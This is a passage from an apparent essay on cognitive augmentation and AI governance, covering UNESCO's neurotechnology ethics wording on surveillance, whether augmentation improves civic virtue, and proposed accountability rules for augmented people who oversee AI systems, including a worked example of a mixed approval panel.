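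A device that improves a citizen's understanding could also give a government more information about her, which would make the repression that Duvenaud fears easier. UNESCO's members agreed that no one should use neurotechnology for social control or to force people to conform, for example in their political opinions.

UNESCO's wording on surveillance may have weakened between the draft of May 2025 and the adopted version. The draft, as quoted in The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025), opposed any use of neurotechnology for "surveillance of mental states". UNESCO's summary of the adopted version mentions only "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance". A government could try to satisfy the later wording by passing a law that allowed the surveillance. The draft also opposed interrogating people with neurotechnology without their consent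 and using brain data to nudge voters through political messaging.

Today's implants decode free-ranging thoughts mostly as gibberish, so they couldn't identify dissidents. Cruder monitoring is more plausible. UNESCO describes devices that detect fatigue and stress in truck drivers, and an employer or a police force could use similar signals to see who becomes tense during a political speech. Tension wouldn't reveal what a person thought, so people could be falsely accused, but an authoritarian government might not care.

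Modules that write to the brain would be more dangerous, and the people who oversee AI would be the most valuable targets. A government that controlled the modules of everyone who inspected AI systems could, without persuading any voters, make the inspectors calm about its own projects and anxious about its opponents'.

### Whether augmentation would make better citizens

Jefferson and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that augmentation could increase civic virtue, the qualities a person needs to be a good citizen. Some of these are cognitive, such as knowing what the candidates propose, and others are motivational, such as tolerance and a willingness to take part. People who learn faster would get more from their education and from the news, and surveys suggest that better-informed citizens are also more tolerant and more likely to vote.

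The evidence mostly comes from education, though. Better-informed people might vote more because they grew up in politically active families. Jefferson and colleagues cite studies that tried to rule out such explanations and still found that education and cognitive ability improve political outcomes. But schools also teach history and make students argue with people they disagree with, which a memory implant wouldn't do. Jefferson and colleagues therefore limit this part of their claim to augmentation that people use together with education. They also concede that greater intelligence can serve a person's existing prejudices.

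Researchers disagree about the extent to which greater intelligence improves character. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* (Pavarini, McKeown and Singh, 2018) says that the two are intertwined, and that even a longer attention span can improve moral behaviour. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) sees little hope in interventions aimed at moral emotions and more in education and general cognitive enhancement. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) replies to Harris that cognitive enhancement is not enough, because it is easier to do harm than good.

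For AI governance, small improvements across the whole population might still be useful. Some theorists whom Jefferson and colleagues discuss think democracy can cope with ignorant voters because their errors are random and cancel out. Errors are less likely to cancel out if most voters get their information from the same few AI models. Others think a democracy needs only a small group of informed citizens who watch the expert governors and raise the alarm. Augmented overseers would do a similar job, which depends on everyone else recognizing when an alarm is genuine.

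### Augmented overseers who answer to everyone else

A government could let anyone become augmented and still be strict about who gets power over AI. The table lists some rules it might use. Several come from published proposals, most of which were made for other purposes. The rest are inferences from the problems described above. Nobody has tested any of the rules on augmented officials.

| Rule | What it would guard against | Where it comes from |
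|---|---|---|
| Choose visibly altruistic people before augmenting them | Candidates who want power | Published, for alignment researchers |
| Log every update to the module and let outsiders audit it | Changes to the overseer's thinking after her appointment | Published, for medical implants |
| Let her refuse the module or stop using it at any time | Coercion by her employer | Published, for workers |
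| Let unaugmented people help design the board | Augmented people writing their own rules | Extends Blodgett-Ford's argument about voting |
| Disclose who made the module, and bar her from judging that company's systems | Conflicts of interest | Inference |
| Give her a fixed term, with recall before it ends | Overseers who can't be removed | Inference |
| Require the agreement of augmented and unaugmented members | Decisions that only one group accepts | Inference |

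Disclosing who makes and funds an overseer's module would matter immediately. For example, an overseer who used a Merge Labs module to assess an OpenAI system would be relying on a company that OpenAI helped to fund. Barring her from such cases is easy while many companies make modules. But if all good modules came from the few companies that build the leading AI systems, hardly any overseers would be eligible to assess AI systems.

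Recall requires unaugmented people to judge someone whose work they can't fully follow. They could look at how many planted flaws she had caught, whether she had hidden a conflict of interest, and how her past decisions had turned out. But she might be persuasive enough to talk her way out of a justified dismissal. A fixed, non-renewable term avoids this problem because she has to leave however persuasive she is. Her authority would end, but she would keep her abilities, and probably the implant too if removing it was dangerous. An AI company would be very keen to hire her, so the board would also need a rule about that.

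Using a mixed panel for accountability can mean rejecting many safe systems. In a hypothetical panel where both halves must approve a system, the augmented half misses a dangerous flaw 10 per cent of the time and the unaugmented half 60 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, the panel approves only 6 per cent of dangerous systems. But if the augmented half also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of safe systems and the unaugmented half 30 per cent, the panel rejects about a third of all safe systems. The gain in safety would be smaller if unaugmented members relied on what their augmented colleagues told them.

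The panel might be worth having anyway. Its unaugmented members could refuse a risk on behalf of the people who would bear it, and they could notice if their colleagues kept favouring augmented people. Finding technical flaws wouldn't be their main job. Blodgett-Ford argues that voting rights aren't legitimate if the people who receive them had no part in designing the system. Protection by overseers isn't legitimate either if nobody else chose them.

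Choosing and recalling overseers also requires an electorate. A national board can be accountable to voters through a parliament, but a superintelligence built in one country could harm people in every country. An augmented overseer in the United States or China could satisfy every rule in the table without being accountable to anyone in the rest of the world.
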